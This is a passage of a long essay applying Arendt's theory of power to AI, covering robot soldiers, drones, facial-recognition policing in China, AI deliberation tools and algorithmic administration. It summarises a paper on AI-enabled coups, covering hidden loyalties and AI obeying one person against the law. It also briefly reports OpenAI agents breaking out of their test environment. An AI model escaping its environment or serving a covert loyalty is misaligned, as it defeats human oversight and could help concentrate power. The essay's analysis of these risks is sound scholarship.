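Arendt allowed that one invention, robot soldiers, could change this. They would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might permit "one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". She took the idea from the engineer M. W. Thring, who had predicted in a 1968 book that robots would make human soldiers obsolete within a very few years. She repeated his forecast in the same chapter in which she mocked experts for turning their hypotheses into facts, and it was badly wrong about the date.

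Arendt worried about robots even though she had just dismissed every other improvement in weapons. A better gun does more damage but still needs someone willing to fire it. She notes elsewhere in the book that one machine gunner can hold hundreds of well-organized people at bay, so the number of willing people a ruler needs had already fallen a long way, but robot soldiers would reduce it to zero.

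However, they would refute only part of her theory. Large-scale violence would no longer depend on power among the people who use it. It still could not create power, though the ruler might not care about that.

For the exception to come true, the machines would have to do much more than shoot. They would have to find opponents in a crowded city and keep working if the mechanics stayed at home. They would also have to obey one person, even when a general or a programmer tried to take control of them. If three ministers had to approve every order, the ruler would still need their support. He would also have to keep his opponents from getting the machines. Arendt points out that for a long time the National Liberation Front in Vietnam fought the Americans with American-made weapons.

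Arendt wrote "completely", but a ruler may not have to replace every soldier. Suppose he orders a hundred soldiers to fire on a crowd. One will refuse whatever the others do, another will refuse if he sees one refusal, a third if he sees two, and so on up to the last, who will refuse only if the other ninety-nine have. The first refusal leads to all the others, and nobody fires. (The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same reasoning about rioters in 1978.) If the ruler replaces the soldier who was waiting for ten refusals with a machine that obeys, ten soldiers still refuse, but the next is waiting for eleven, so he and the 88 after him fire.

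By automating one percent of his force, the ruler has kept control of all of it. In a real army, many soldiers would have similar breaking points, so one machine would rarely make such a difference. Soldiers who watched a machine fire on a crowd might also be quicker to refuse orders. But the example fits Arendt's view that obedience rests on shared opinion, because a machine has no opinion that the soldiers beside it could share.

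### Drones and the people behind them

Roger Berkowitz, founder of the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College, applied the robot-soldier passage to drones in Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013). He read Arendt's warning to mean that drones could remove the political limit on violence. A government that uses violence to make up for lost support normally loses more support, including that of the people it needs to carry out the violence, but with drones it could continue for longer. Most opponents of drones at the time objected instead to assassinations, and General Stanley McChrystal had called drones new tools in an old activity.

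Berkowitz acknowledged that no tyrant is fully independent, since people have to build, program and maintain drones. But he argued that a programmer or an electrician can justify doing his job in a violent state far more easily than a soldier or a secret agent can. This seems psychologically right, because the Guardsman at Berkeley could see the students he was supposed to attack, while somebody who updates navigation software may not know whom it will be used against, and the same software could guide an ambulance.

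The drones of that period were still far from robot soldiers, since they moved people out of danger but continued to depend on them. In 2011 the *Los Angeles Times* reported an Air Force estimate that it took about 168 people to keep a single Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, more than an F-16 fighter needed for a mission.

Technical workers have also refused more often than Berkowitz's argument might suggest. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. But the program continued with other contractors. When a company withdraws from a contract, the government has time to find another, which it does not have when soldiers facing a crowd refuse orders.

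### Taking over a state without accomplices

Arendt's exception concerns a ruler who already has a state. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to someone who wants to seize one. In the past, anyone who tried this needed many people to cooperate, or at least stand aside, and some of them usually would not. In Moscow in August 1991, for instance, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. Davidson and his co-authors argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of the people a coup has depended on, removing one of the main checks on a small group, or even a single person, seizing power.

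The paper identifies three sources of danger. A head of state or of a company could openly put AI systems in important positions and have them obey him rather than the law. Someone could give AI systems a loyalty hidden from their other users. Or a few people could have sole access to much more capable AI than anyone else. The paper recommends that developers train AI systems not to assist coups, that outsiders inspect systems for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the best systems.

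The argument goes further than Arendt's because it covers officials and advisers as well as soldiers. This matters because a ruler whose soldiers obey can still fail without civilian cooperation. In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The troops did as he wanted, but workers called a general strike, senior civil servants would not carry out his orders, and the central bank refused him money. He gave up after four days. Robot soldiers would not have helped Kapp much, because he already had soldiers and lacked clerks, railway workers and bankers. Someone attempting a similar coup with AI agents that could run the ministries would depend less on civil servants.

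It is hard to say how soon anyone could rule without people's support. That would require AI that reliably obeys one person even against the law, and the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 were not reliably obedient. A plotter who could not trust his AI systems would want people to watch them, and he would then have to trust those people.

An AI system trained to refuse to help overthrow a government, as recommended, does for the public some of what the Guardsman did. But Hungarian demonstrators won over soldiers in 1956, and nobody can win over a machine in that way. Whoever controls its training can also remove the refusal, so the safeguard depends on requiring several people to agree before anyone changes it.

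### How often support decides the outcome

All of this assumes that rulers fall when people stop cooperating. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria J. Stephan tested this on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government or liberate a territory. According to Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth examined nearly 160 variables, including who took part and how strong the state was. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded far more often than violent ones, which Chenoweth had not expected.

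Chenoweth (2020) extended the count to 2019 in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*. A campaign counts as a success if it achieves its aim through its own efforts within a year of its peak.

| Campaigns that began and ended between 1900 and 2019 | Succeeded | Limited success | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | 51% | 16% | 33% |
| Violent | 26% | 12% | 61% |

Chenoweth's explanation is close to Arendt's. Nonviolent campaigns attract more people from more parts of society, so more participants have ties to the people a regime relies on. In Serbia in 2000, security forces ignored orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, many white business owners publicly supported the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. In Sudan in 2019, unions and professional associations stopped cooperating with the government. Of these groups, only the Serbian security forces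 carried guns, which suggests that soldiers are one of several groups whose refusal to cooperate can bring a ruler down.

The comparison is a limited test of Arendt's view. People may choose nonviolence where they already expect it to work, although Chenoweth found that nonviolent campaigns still did better after accounting for the type of regime, its repression and its military capacity. A third of the nonviolent campaigns failed outright. Soldiers often obeyed orders in those cases, as Arendt thought Stalin's soldiers would have if Gandhi had faced him.

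Syria shows how long a ruler can last by force. Bashar al-Assad answered a nonviolent uprising in 2011 with military force and later with chemical weapons. Writing two years afterwards, Berkowitz thought Assad had kept his position but damaged his power beyond repair. That judgment looked doubtful for a decade, until rebels took the country in under two weeks in December 2024 as large parts of the army abandoned their posts. Assad had also depended on Russia and Iran, which were busy elsewhere, so Arendt's theory explains his fall only in part. He might still be in power if his army had been made up of machines that didn't desert.

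Resistance has also become less successful. In each decade from the 1960s until about 2010, more than 40 percent of nonviolent revolutions succeeded, and in the 1990s 65 percent did. Since 2010 fewer than 34 percent have succeeded, even though people started 96 nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, compared with a previous record of 60. Only 8 percent of violent campaigns succeeded in the same period.

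Chenoweth attributes the decline in nonviolent campaigns' success mostly to changes in the movements rather than to better surveillance. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3 percent after 2010. Organizers relied too much on demonstrations, which social media made easy to arrange, and too little on strikes. More than half of the nonviolent movements had a violent fringe, up from about a third, which gave governments an excuse for repression.

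These causes are harder to separate from the state's behavior than Chenoweth suggests. The same article notes that online organizing makes it easier for governments to single out dissidents and that governments often provoke the violence themselves. If people stay home because they expect the police to identify them, the movement is smaller, and the statistics will show this as weakness in the movement even though the state caused it.

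### Cameras in place of informers

Berkowitz (2022) returned to the robot-soldier passage nine years later in *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*, and set it beside a warning by the investor George Soros that AI is morally neutral in theory but in practice helps repressive regimes and endangers open societies. The best evidence on this concerns facial recognition in China, which replaces some of the informers, rather than the soldiers, that a ruler used to need.

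In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest in China with records of local police purchases. When unrest rose by one standard deviation in a prefecture (an area roughly the size of a large city and its surroundings), police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, evidently because the police thought the technology would help.

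The researchers used the weather to test whether facial recognition reduced unrest. They couldn't simply compare places with more and less of the technology, because the police bought the most where they expected trouble. Weather affects the likelihood of protests, but the police don't control it. The researchers used a statistical procedure to identify the weather conditions that best predicted unrest, then tested whether those conditions led to less unrest in places where the police already had more facial recognition.

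An increase of one standard deviation in police facial recognition technology reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter, though two of the four versions of this estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result was clearer where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, and the combination cut the effect roughly in half. Cameras without facial recognition made no difference, nor did AI that other government departments had bought, so the explanation is probably not just that these places had richer or more modern governments.

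Beraja and colleagues do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. They also cannot say exactly how the technology worked. The police might use it to identify new faces at a protest or to follow suspects, and some people may have been too afraid to turn up.

Two of the findings suggest that surveillance can make a ruler less dependent on the police's willingness to obey, even without replacing them with robots. A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer people, and more of those they hired worked at desks instead of on patrol. An officer who might have refused to charge a crowd is now more likely to be checking matches on a screen, a job like that of Berkowitz's programmer. And because fewer protests take place, the remaining police have fewer occasions to refuse orders. Such surveillance may also affect people's trust in one another, a question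 Arendt discussed under the heading of terror.

The study measured a reduction in unrest, so the Chinese police may still be important and a large enough crowd could still have power. A ruler who faces less unrest may still depend heavily on people if it breaks out. But he depends on them less often, and that dependence is of little use to his subjects if nobody tests it.

### Armed machines and pledges of human control

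Machines have taken over more of the work of surveillance than of armed attacks. UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish drones capable of attacking without a link to an operator, but the report did not establish whether any of them had chosen a target on its own. In Ukraine, some drones have software that completes the last part of an attack when jamming cuts the radio link. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade announced that it had captured a Russian position without infantry, using only drones and ground robots steered by people. To the enemy, this is close to a robot army, but the commander still needed willing operators.

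Police forces have been more cautious about arming machines. In 2016, officers in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives carried by a remote-controlled robot. In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let the police use robots this way, but they reversed the decision within days after the public objected. An officer operated the robot in Dallas, and San Francisco's robots would also have needed an officer to operate them.

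The day after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In an interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He thought competition over the technology would not affect the agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that China, in its more general account of the meeting, said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

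The two governments had already agreed in September on a channel for dealing with AI incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But Voice of America noted that the November agreement on military decisions did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how it will work. Bessent spoke once of "any military decisions" and another time only of major operations. A drone that picks its own target during a battle someone else has ordered would break the agreement only if it covers all military decisions.

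Even a clear and binding version would not deal with Arendt's worry. Bessent's formula was that no major operation should start "without a human being involved", and the man with the push button would satisfy that rule. Such a rule protects against the serious danger of machines starting a war by mistake. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was a false alarm. But the rule does not protect people from a ruler who gives the order on purpose. For that, it matters how many people have to agree and whether they can safely refuse. The agreement also concerns armies, while the people most likely to face a government's machines at home are demonstrators confronted by the police.

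### Who could still refuse?

The most common reply to the robot-soldier argument is that every machine depends on people. Somebody has to mine the metals, make the chips, keep the power stations running and replace the parts. A ruler who dismissed his soldiers would still depend on these workers, and some of them are much harder to replace than an ordinary soldier.

The reply is correct but incomplete, and the collapse of Kapp's government after four days in Berlin supports it. Chenoweth also thinks general strikes can put more pressure on a government than demonstrations, because they disrupt economic life. During the pandemic, workers in food supply and health care often won immediate concessions by walking out. People who supply an army of machines could do the same if they can organize.

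But a refusal far back in the supply chain works slowly. A soldier who lowers his rifle immediately protects the people in front of him. If workers in a chip factory strike, the ruler can still use the drones already in the warehouse, and may need only a week. Weapons can be stored, as Arendt observed, but the strikers keep their power only as long as they hold together.

The workers may also live in another country. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms became about three times as likely to start exporting after police in a restless area gave them a contract. A ruler who imports his surveillance system does not need his own subjects to build it. He depends instead on a foreign company and its government. This dependence can constrain him, since they may cut him off, but it gives his subjects no say unless they can persuade the foreigners.

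Operators and maintenance crews are a better safeguard, because they are close enough to know what the machines are doing and can stop them quickly. There are fewer of them than there were soldiers, so each one matters more, but the ruler can also more easily pay them well and watch them closely. He can train replacements too. Arendt argued that slave masters could rule slaves who far outnumbered them because the masters stood by one another, and a well-paid technical staff could do the same.

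Rulers therefore still need people in 2026, and probably will for as long as machines cannot repair and supply themselves. But well before rulers can do without people, they could come to depend on fewer and different people, with weaker ties to the protesters. A conscript often has a cousin among the demonstrators, while the engineer who services the drones may have grown up in another city or never have visited the country.

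## When AI coordinates people, are they still acting in concert?

Groups also use AI to run their own affairs without a ruler telling them to. A parents' association might have an AI system translate its meetings, write its letters and divide up the chores for the summer fair. The parents are still doing something together, but the system now does some of the tasks that used to connect them. Whether this counts as acting in concert depends on what people must do themselves for power in Arendt's sense to exist between them.

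### Four tests from Arendt's texts

Arendt's books suggest four conditions for acting in concert, though she never listed them. The first is that people speak for themselves in front of one another. In *The Human Condition*, she argues that anyone can describe what a person is, such as a dentist or a good cook, but only the person's own words and deeds show who that person is. Without speech, she argues, "performing robots" might get the same things done, but nobody would have acted.

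Each participant also has to be free to start something nobody planned, because action in Arendt's sense is a beginning. They have to deal with each other as equals. In *On Revolution*, Arendt says the Greek city, not nature, made its citizens equal, which leaves open whether a well-designed tool could do the same. Finally, they have to support the result rather than just comply with it. Support shows in what people do later, when keeping to the plan means giving something up, so a vote at the end doesn't settle whether they support the result.

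Few human meetings pass all four tests. On many parish councils the chair sets the agenda, two people do most of the talking and the rest go along with them. A fair comparison would be between an AI tool and the kind of meeting it would replace, rather than Arendt's picture of Athens.

The American philosopher Michael Bratman requires less in *Shared Agency* (2014). On his account, two people paint a house together if each intends that they both paint it, their plans for the details fit together, each is ready to adjust to the other, and all this is out in the open between them. If one insists on red and the other on blue, they have no shared intention. But they may have different reasons for painting, and neither has to explain them. An app could assign each of them a wall and a paint color, and they would still be painting the house together.

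Arendt would classify this as work rather than action. Bratman limits his account to small groups in which nobody has authority over anybody else, so he does not claim to explain politics. His conditions are still useful because they are less demanding than Arendt's. If people coordinated by an AI system do not meet even his conditions, Arendt's high standards are not the only reason to doubt that they are acting in concert.

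### Translation and summary

Translation is the easiest case. Suppose the tenants of a building speak Polish, Bengali and English, and an AI system interprets at their meetings. Each tenant still speaks, sees who answers, and can propose a rent strike that was not on the agenda. Without the system, the Bengali speakers might have stayed at home or relied on one bilingual neighbor, who would have had considerable control over what they heard. The main risk is that the system translates one language worse than another, making some tenants seem less intelligent than they are.

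Summaries take more away, because they show what people think but not who thinks it or how far they would go. A tenant might join a rent strike if she heard her cautious neighbor say he would, but not because she read that a third of the building opposes the new rent. A summary is also likely to leave out a strange proposal that only one person made, and most new undertakings start that way. Both problems are manageable if people can look up the original remarks and see who made them, but that becomes harder with a thousand remarks, which nobody has time to read.

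### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind tested whether AI can write a statement that a group agrees on. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which is called the "Habermas Machine" after the philosopher. Groups of about five British residents considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote a short opinion in private. One language model turned the opinions into many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. A voting rule then used these predicted rankings to pick the best statements.

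The participants ranked the resulting statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, again in private. The system produced revised statements, and they voted once more. One question took about 15 minutes. Altogether 5,734 people took part in the experiments, of which these are the main ones:

| Experiment | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's statement against a human mediator's | 439, in 75 groups | Participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time |
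| Revised statement against the first one | 1,692, in 349 groups | Participants preferred the revised one 64% to 68% of the time |
| Views before and after using the machine | The same 1,692 | Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points |
| Reading and rating each other's opinions, with no mediator | 372, in 75 groups | Agreement did not change |
| Online citizens' assembly, three weekly sessions | 200, representative of the UK population | Agreement rose, and on five of nine questions there was some evidence that groups moved in the same direction |

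In the assembly, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, while views on Brexit did not change. The human mediators were fellow participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, not professionals, and they could not revise their statements. In the rounds they won, views converged about as much as with the machine, so the convergence may come from private mediation in general rather than anything special about AI. The people without a mediator rated each other's written opinions but never talked, so the study does not compare the machine with ordinary conversation.

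The machine does best on equality. Minorities made up 29 percent of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had exactly that weight in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones. Confident talkers gain nothing from being loud, whereas they can in a face-to-face meeting.

But the participants never speak before one another. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández counts only four times when they take part, twice to write and twice to evaluate, always alone. He calls them "political patients" rather than agents. He also objects that a language model generated the questions from the designers' examples, and that the designers then removed questions they thought would provoke offensive comments. Nobody in the groups could have added a new subject. That fault is easy to correct, since he concedes that a group could use the machine on a subject of its own.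 It would be harder to let participants speak before one another, because the method depends on their working in private.

Several critics think the machine has the wrong goal. Palomo Hernández complains that its design treats a discussion without agreement as a failure. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe uses Habermas's own theory to question AI-generated consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never held that discussion should be organized to reach consensus. Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this objection when they said that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of a disagreement.

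For Arendt, the more serious gap is that these groups, unlike the strikers in Czechoslovakia, had no shared undertaking afterwards. Five people who endorsed a paragraph on prisons had not agreed to do anything about prisons, and they had no way of finding each other the following week. On Bratman's account, they might still have written the paragraph together, since each knew that the others were contributing and could adjust to what came back. On Arendt's account, they should also be able to count on one another for something beyond writing it.

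The machine's developers acknowledge part of this problem in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They write that people who never interact may not develop trust, empathy or reciprocity, and that a policy everyone supports in principle may fail without trust. To include a thousand residents, they propose that the machine find common ground within 100 virtual tables of ten people, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. Residents could check the statement at each level for views that nobody had expressed, which would be hard to do with a single summary of a thousand opinions.

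Many people may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of such tools, reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. Without the skeptics, a group will agree more easily, but its agreement will count for less. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, recommends using AI to support the human side of deliberation. Following this advice, a group could have AI write a first draft and then argue about it in person.

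### Delegates and simulated publics

In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where AI delegates take part in discussions while their users do something else. Each user's delegate interviews her, keeps notes on her views and joins discussions on a schedule she sets. It writes an opinion on her behalf, may propose a joint statement, and ranks the statements other delegates propose. A voting rule then picks the winning statement. She can correct anything her delegate has written, but she doesn't need to know that most of these discussions are happening.

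By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. The opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than those based on a fresh interview about the topic, though only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the language model's leanings rather than the users'. The users rarely noticed or rarely minded, since only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents ever revised one, despite weekly emails asking them to check.

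The agents deal with each other on equal terms, but their users don't speak or begin anything, and it is hard to say that people support a result they haven't heard of. Most of these discussions also fail Bratman's conditions, because people can't intend to take part in a joint activity they don't know about.

Arendt accepted some forms of delegation. The councils she admired sent delegates to higher councils, but the members knew these delegates and had chosen them. In *On Revolution*, she argued that a representative can look after other people's interests, because he can find out what they are, but can't do the same with their opinions. She thought people have only moods about a matter until they have discussed it openly. On this view, an AI agent could reasonably bargain over the price of a boiler, but it could not tell a meeting what its user thinks about immigration if she has never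 discussed the subject with anyone who disagrees.

AI agents that bargain for people can also do harm even when they work as intended. Suppose each farmer on the canal has an agent, and every night the agents divide the water exactly as the farmers would have. These agents fit some researchers' definition of a faithful digital representative, which is one that leads the group to the outcome its user would have reached in person. The farmers get as much water as they would have by bargaining themselves, but they never learn which neighbor gives way in a dry year and which one cheats. They would need to know this if the canal company cut off the supply.

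A "digital twin" that predicts how someone would vote is even further from Arendt's idea of speaking for oneself. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested six language models using data from 267 Brazilians who had chosen between pairs of policy proposals during the 2022 presidential election. He trained the models on half of the participants and had them predict the other half's choices from characteristics such as age, education and political orientation. The best model was right about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. All six models predicted the choices of liberals better than those of conservatives, and the choices of graduates better than those of people without a degree.

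These twins had no record of the choices of the person they stood in for. They were given facts about her, for example that she was a liberal graduate of 26 from Rio de Janeiro, and made the choices typical of such people. In Arendt's terms, these facts describe what someone is, not who she is. A twin with a long record of her choices would predict better, but it would still have trouble predicting her choice when she changes her mind.

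The method looks useful for improving opinion polls. When Gudiño-Rosero added predictions to the answers of a random 5 percent of participants, the match with the whole group's preferences rose from about 30 to about 75 percent. Researchers have also built simulated publics, in which AI agents hold discussions without any human taking part. Low and colleagues point out that the people these agents imitate cannot see or correct what the agents do. A government could use a simulated public to find out whether a tax will be unpopular. But it shouldn't treat the simulation as consent, and the simulated citizens can't withdraw their support if it does.

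### Software that assigns tasks

*Old Facts, New Beginnings* (Herzog, 2021) describes a team of officials who meet every day to share out cases until an algorithm starts assigning them. The meetings were partly a chore, but they also let the officials ask whether the office was treating some group of people badly or had the right goals. Herzog, a political philosopher, calls such occasions "Arendtian practices", in which people meet as equals, exchange views, make decisions together and sometimes begin something new.

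She contrasts these practices with algorithmic decisions on three points. An algorithm sorts people into categories, whereas people who meet can take account of what makes each of them different. An algorithm also projects past patterns into the future, so it can find new means but not new ends. And people who judge a case together can try to see it from each other's positions, while someone facing an algorithm can only guess which answers will produce the result they want.

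Herzog doesn't want to ban algorithms, which could free people's time for better things. She worries that each new system will look harmless, that nobody will count the meetings lost, and that executives will keep their meetings while clerks and patients lose theirs. The last prediction seems likely, since the people who buy the software decide whom it will manage.

Part of Herzog's contrast is out of date. She wrote that it makes no sense to try to convince an algorithm, but users can now discuss nearly any subject with a language model, and it often changes its answer when they give it a reason. An official could tell the assignment system that a case needs two people, and it might assign a second. Her argument about the lost meeting still holds, because each official would be talking to the system alone. Herzog also departs from Arendt by looking for action in workplaces, but the Hungarian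 factory councils suggest that this is justified.

Assignment software fails all four tests if the workers only follow its instructions. It usually fails Bratman's conditions too, since an app can assign a cook and a courier to the same order without their intending to do anything together. But the software does not always keep workers apart. In August 2016, Deliveroo couriers in London went on strike against a new pay scheme, and the company gave up imposing it on them. The app had been sending them to wait for orders at the same spots, where they got to know each other and began something the company had not planned.

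### Is AI administration rule by Nobody?

Whether AI administration is what Arendt called rule by Nobody depends on who can change what the system does. It may look like a purer form of it than human bureaucracy, since a clerk who cannot change a rule can still feel ashamed of it.

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Lazar offers a way to tell whether people coordinated by AI are still acting in concert. Automatic authorities are automated systems that some people use to exercise power over others by largely determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. Lazar assesses this power by how strongly a system can affect someone, how much of her life it affects, and how many people are in the same position, whereas Arendt understands power as acting together. For example, a company that shifts each voter's opinion very slightly has little power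 over any one voter, but it may have a great deal over the electorate.

On Lazar's account, if a system only carries out rules that a person or company has set and can change, that person or company holds the power. The system itself may hold power if it can affect people substantially, could do otherwise, and is not under anyone's effective control. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already have power over their users in this sense. A system that held power itself would be closer to rule by Nobody than the offices Arendt described, because those offices had officials who could have stopped work.

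Somebody still controls most administrative systems, even if the public can't see who. From 2016 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to demand repayments from people on welfare. It estimated their fortnightly incomes by averaging annual tax figures, which produced false debts for many people with irregular work. Recipients had to disprove these debts, often without reaching a human who could help. Volunteers collected recipients' stories on the website #NotMyDebt, and people who had thought the mistake was their own found that thousands of others had received the same letter. After court cases the government repaid the money, and in 2023 a royal commission named the ministers and officials responsible.

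Somebody had been responsible all along, and it took years of joint effort to find them. The scheme used simple arithmetic, which investigators could reconstruct. If a language model had weighed each case separately, no two letters would have contained quite the same mistake, and the recipients would have had more trouble discovering that they shared a grievance.

### Taiwan's online consultations

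The case for such tools is that they let far more people deliberate than could fit in a hall. If software lets thousands of people work out what they agree on, Arendt's worry about large crowds matters much less.

Taiwan has the best-known example. In the spring of 2014, protesters occupied the parliament for more than three weeks over a trade agreement with China. Programmers from the same civic movement then helped set up vTaiwan, an online process for consulting the public on new laws. In 2015 it took up the dispute between Uber and taxi drivers. Participants used Polis, a program that shows them other people's short statements to agree with, disagree with or skip. They can add statements but cannot reply to anyone's, so there is little point in insults. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements have support in every group. Supporters and opponents of Uber agreed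 on insurance and fair competition. Officials, Uber and the taxi drivers' associations then discussed these points at a meeting that anyone could watch online, and the government adopted many of them.

This process does well on the tests because any participant could introduce a point the organizers had not thought of, every vote counted equally, and the main parties had to answer each other in public. Polis also leaves disagreements visible, whereas the Habermas Machine produces a single text. In 2024 the government went further and texted randomly chosen people to invite them to discuss online fraud. About 450 of them talked in small video groups, and that summer the parliament passed a law requiring platforms to verify who pays for their advertisements.

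This success was only partly due to the software. The government listened in 2015 partly because people had occupied parliament, without using Polis, and shown what they could do together. Officials were never obliged to follow the results. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to start vTaiwan, complained about this, and the process became much less active after 2018. Tools like Polis seem to help people who already have some power to use it well, in larger numbers than before. There is less evidence that such tools can create power among people who have none.

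### The November 2026 dispute

In Taiwan, people used software to help them decide, but in late November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued about whether humans should willingly step aside and let advanced AI make decisions. Mills (2026) reported on the debate in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, writing that some people at Anthropic believed sufficiently advanced systems could eventually take over decisions from humans. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) put it.

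Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft took Amodei's side (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

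Amodei opposes letting AI govern, but he distinguishes this from letting it carry out tasks. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) lists his examples of tasks, including driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. These are fairly clear cases, but sharing out water, assigning shifts and calculating welfare debts are also tasks, and whoever does them decides how other people live. A society could hand over thousands of such tasks, each for a good reason, without voting to let AI govern.

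"Free will" is also an odd name for what Arendt would have wanted to protect. In her essay "What Is Freedom?" she argued that political freedom lies in acting with others, and that people can have free will in complete isolation. A promise that humans will stay in charge would not have satisfied her either, because the man with the push button could keep it too. Amodei's demand for democratic processes comes closer to her concern. But if a parliament approves an AI system once and leaves it to run, it keeps legal control of the system, while citizens may lose their last regular reason to meet.

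## Can automated enforcement of agreements replace promises?

A parliament that approves an AI system once and leaves it to run tries to settle the future with a single decision. Arendt distrusted that ambition, but she thought people could make the future somewhat more reliable by making promises to each other. Programs that carry out agreements automatically now provide some of that reliability. They often bind people who chose them, unlike a ruler's soldiers or cameras.

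### Promising and forgiving

In *The Human Condition*, Arendt says promises deal with two kinds of uncertainty. The first is that nobody can "guarantee today who they will be tomorrow". A tenant who agrees in March to join a rent strike in June may have lost her nerve by then. The second is that people can't know what their actions will lead to, because everyone around them is also free to act. Even if the tenant withholds her rent, the landlord may sell the building, or a neighbor may do something nobody expected. Arendt thought the first uncertainty comes with freedom and the second with sharing a world with others, and she didn't want to abolish either.

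A promise reduces both. The tenants may still change their minds, but each knows that the others are counting on her, and on this one matter they can plan as if June had already come. Promising takes at least two people, since Arendt thought nobody can feel bound by a promise made only to herself. A promise also keeps a group together after the moment of action has passed. The members need to agree on a purpose but don't need a single will, and the promise binds them only for that purpose.

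Arendt also warns that promises, which she calls "isolated islands of certainty in an ocean of uncertainty", stop binding when people stretch them over the whole future to secure their path in every direction. She doesn't say why. Perhaps the more a promise covers, the more likely it is that something will happen that makes keeping it pointless, and people who have seen this a few times stop taking such promises seriously.

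Forgiving deals with the past as promising deals with the future. Nobody can undo a deed, so without forgiveness a person would remain tied to one mistake forever. Arendt had in mind everyday wrongs, which people mostly commit without knowing what they are doing. Revenge is a predictable reaction that keeps the quarrel going. Forgiving is also a reaction, but nobody can predict it, so it is partly a new beginning. People forgive a deed for the sake of the person who did it. Punishment is an alternative to forgiving rather than its opposite, because it can also end the matter.

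### The Mayflower and the sword

Arendt's political model of promising was the Mayflower Compact. The passengers had landed in New England, where their patent was not valid, and some of them were "not well affected to unity", according to an early account quoted in Pilgrim Hall Museum's *The Mayflower Compact*. So in November 1620 they covenanted "solemnly and mutually in the Presence of God and one of another" to form a political body (Project Gutenberg, *The Mayflower Compact*, 1977). According to The History Reader's *The Mayflower Compact*, the agreement bound forty-one people, and even indentured servants could sign if they were adult men. In *On Revolution*, Arendt admired the settlers' confidence that they could create a political body just by promising, though nobody had granted them the power to do so.

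The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He argued that without enforcement, whoever performs his part first puts himself at the other's mercy, because he has no assurance that the other will follow. Hobbes concluded that agreements hold only under a common power that makes breaking them more frightening than keeping them.

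The Compact gives each of them some support. The signers promised "submission and obedience" to the laws they would make, and they called on a God who most of them believed punished oath-breakers. In 1630 the colony hanged one of the signers, John Billington, for murder. So within ten years the settlers could enforce their laws by force, but they had to agree on who would do it. Hobbes has trouble explaining that agreement, because the people who enforce the laws must already be able to rely on each other.

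### How a smart contract works

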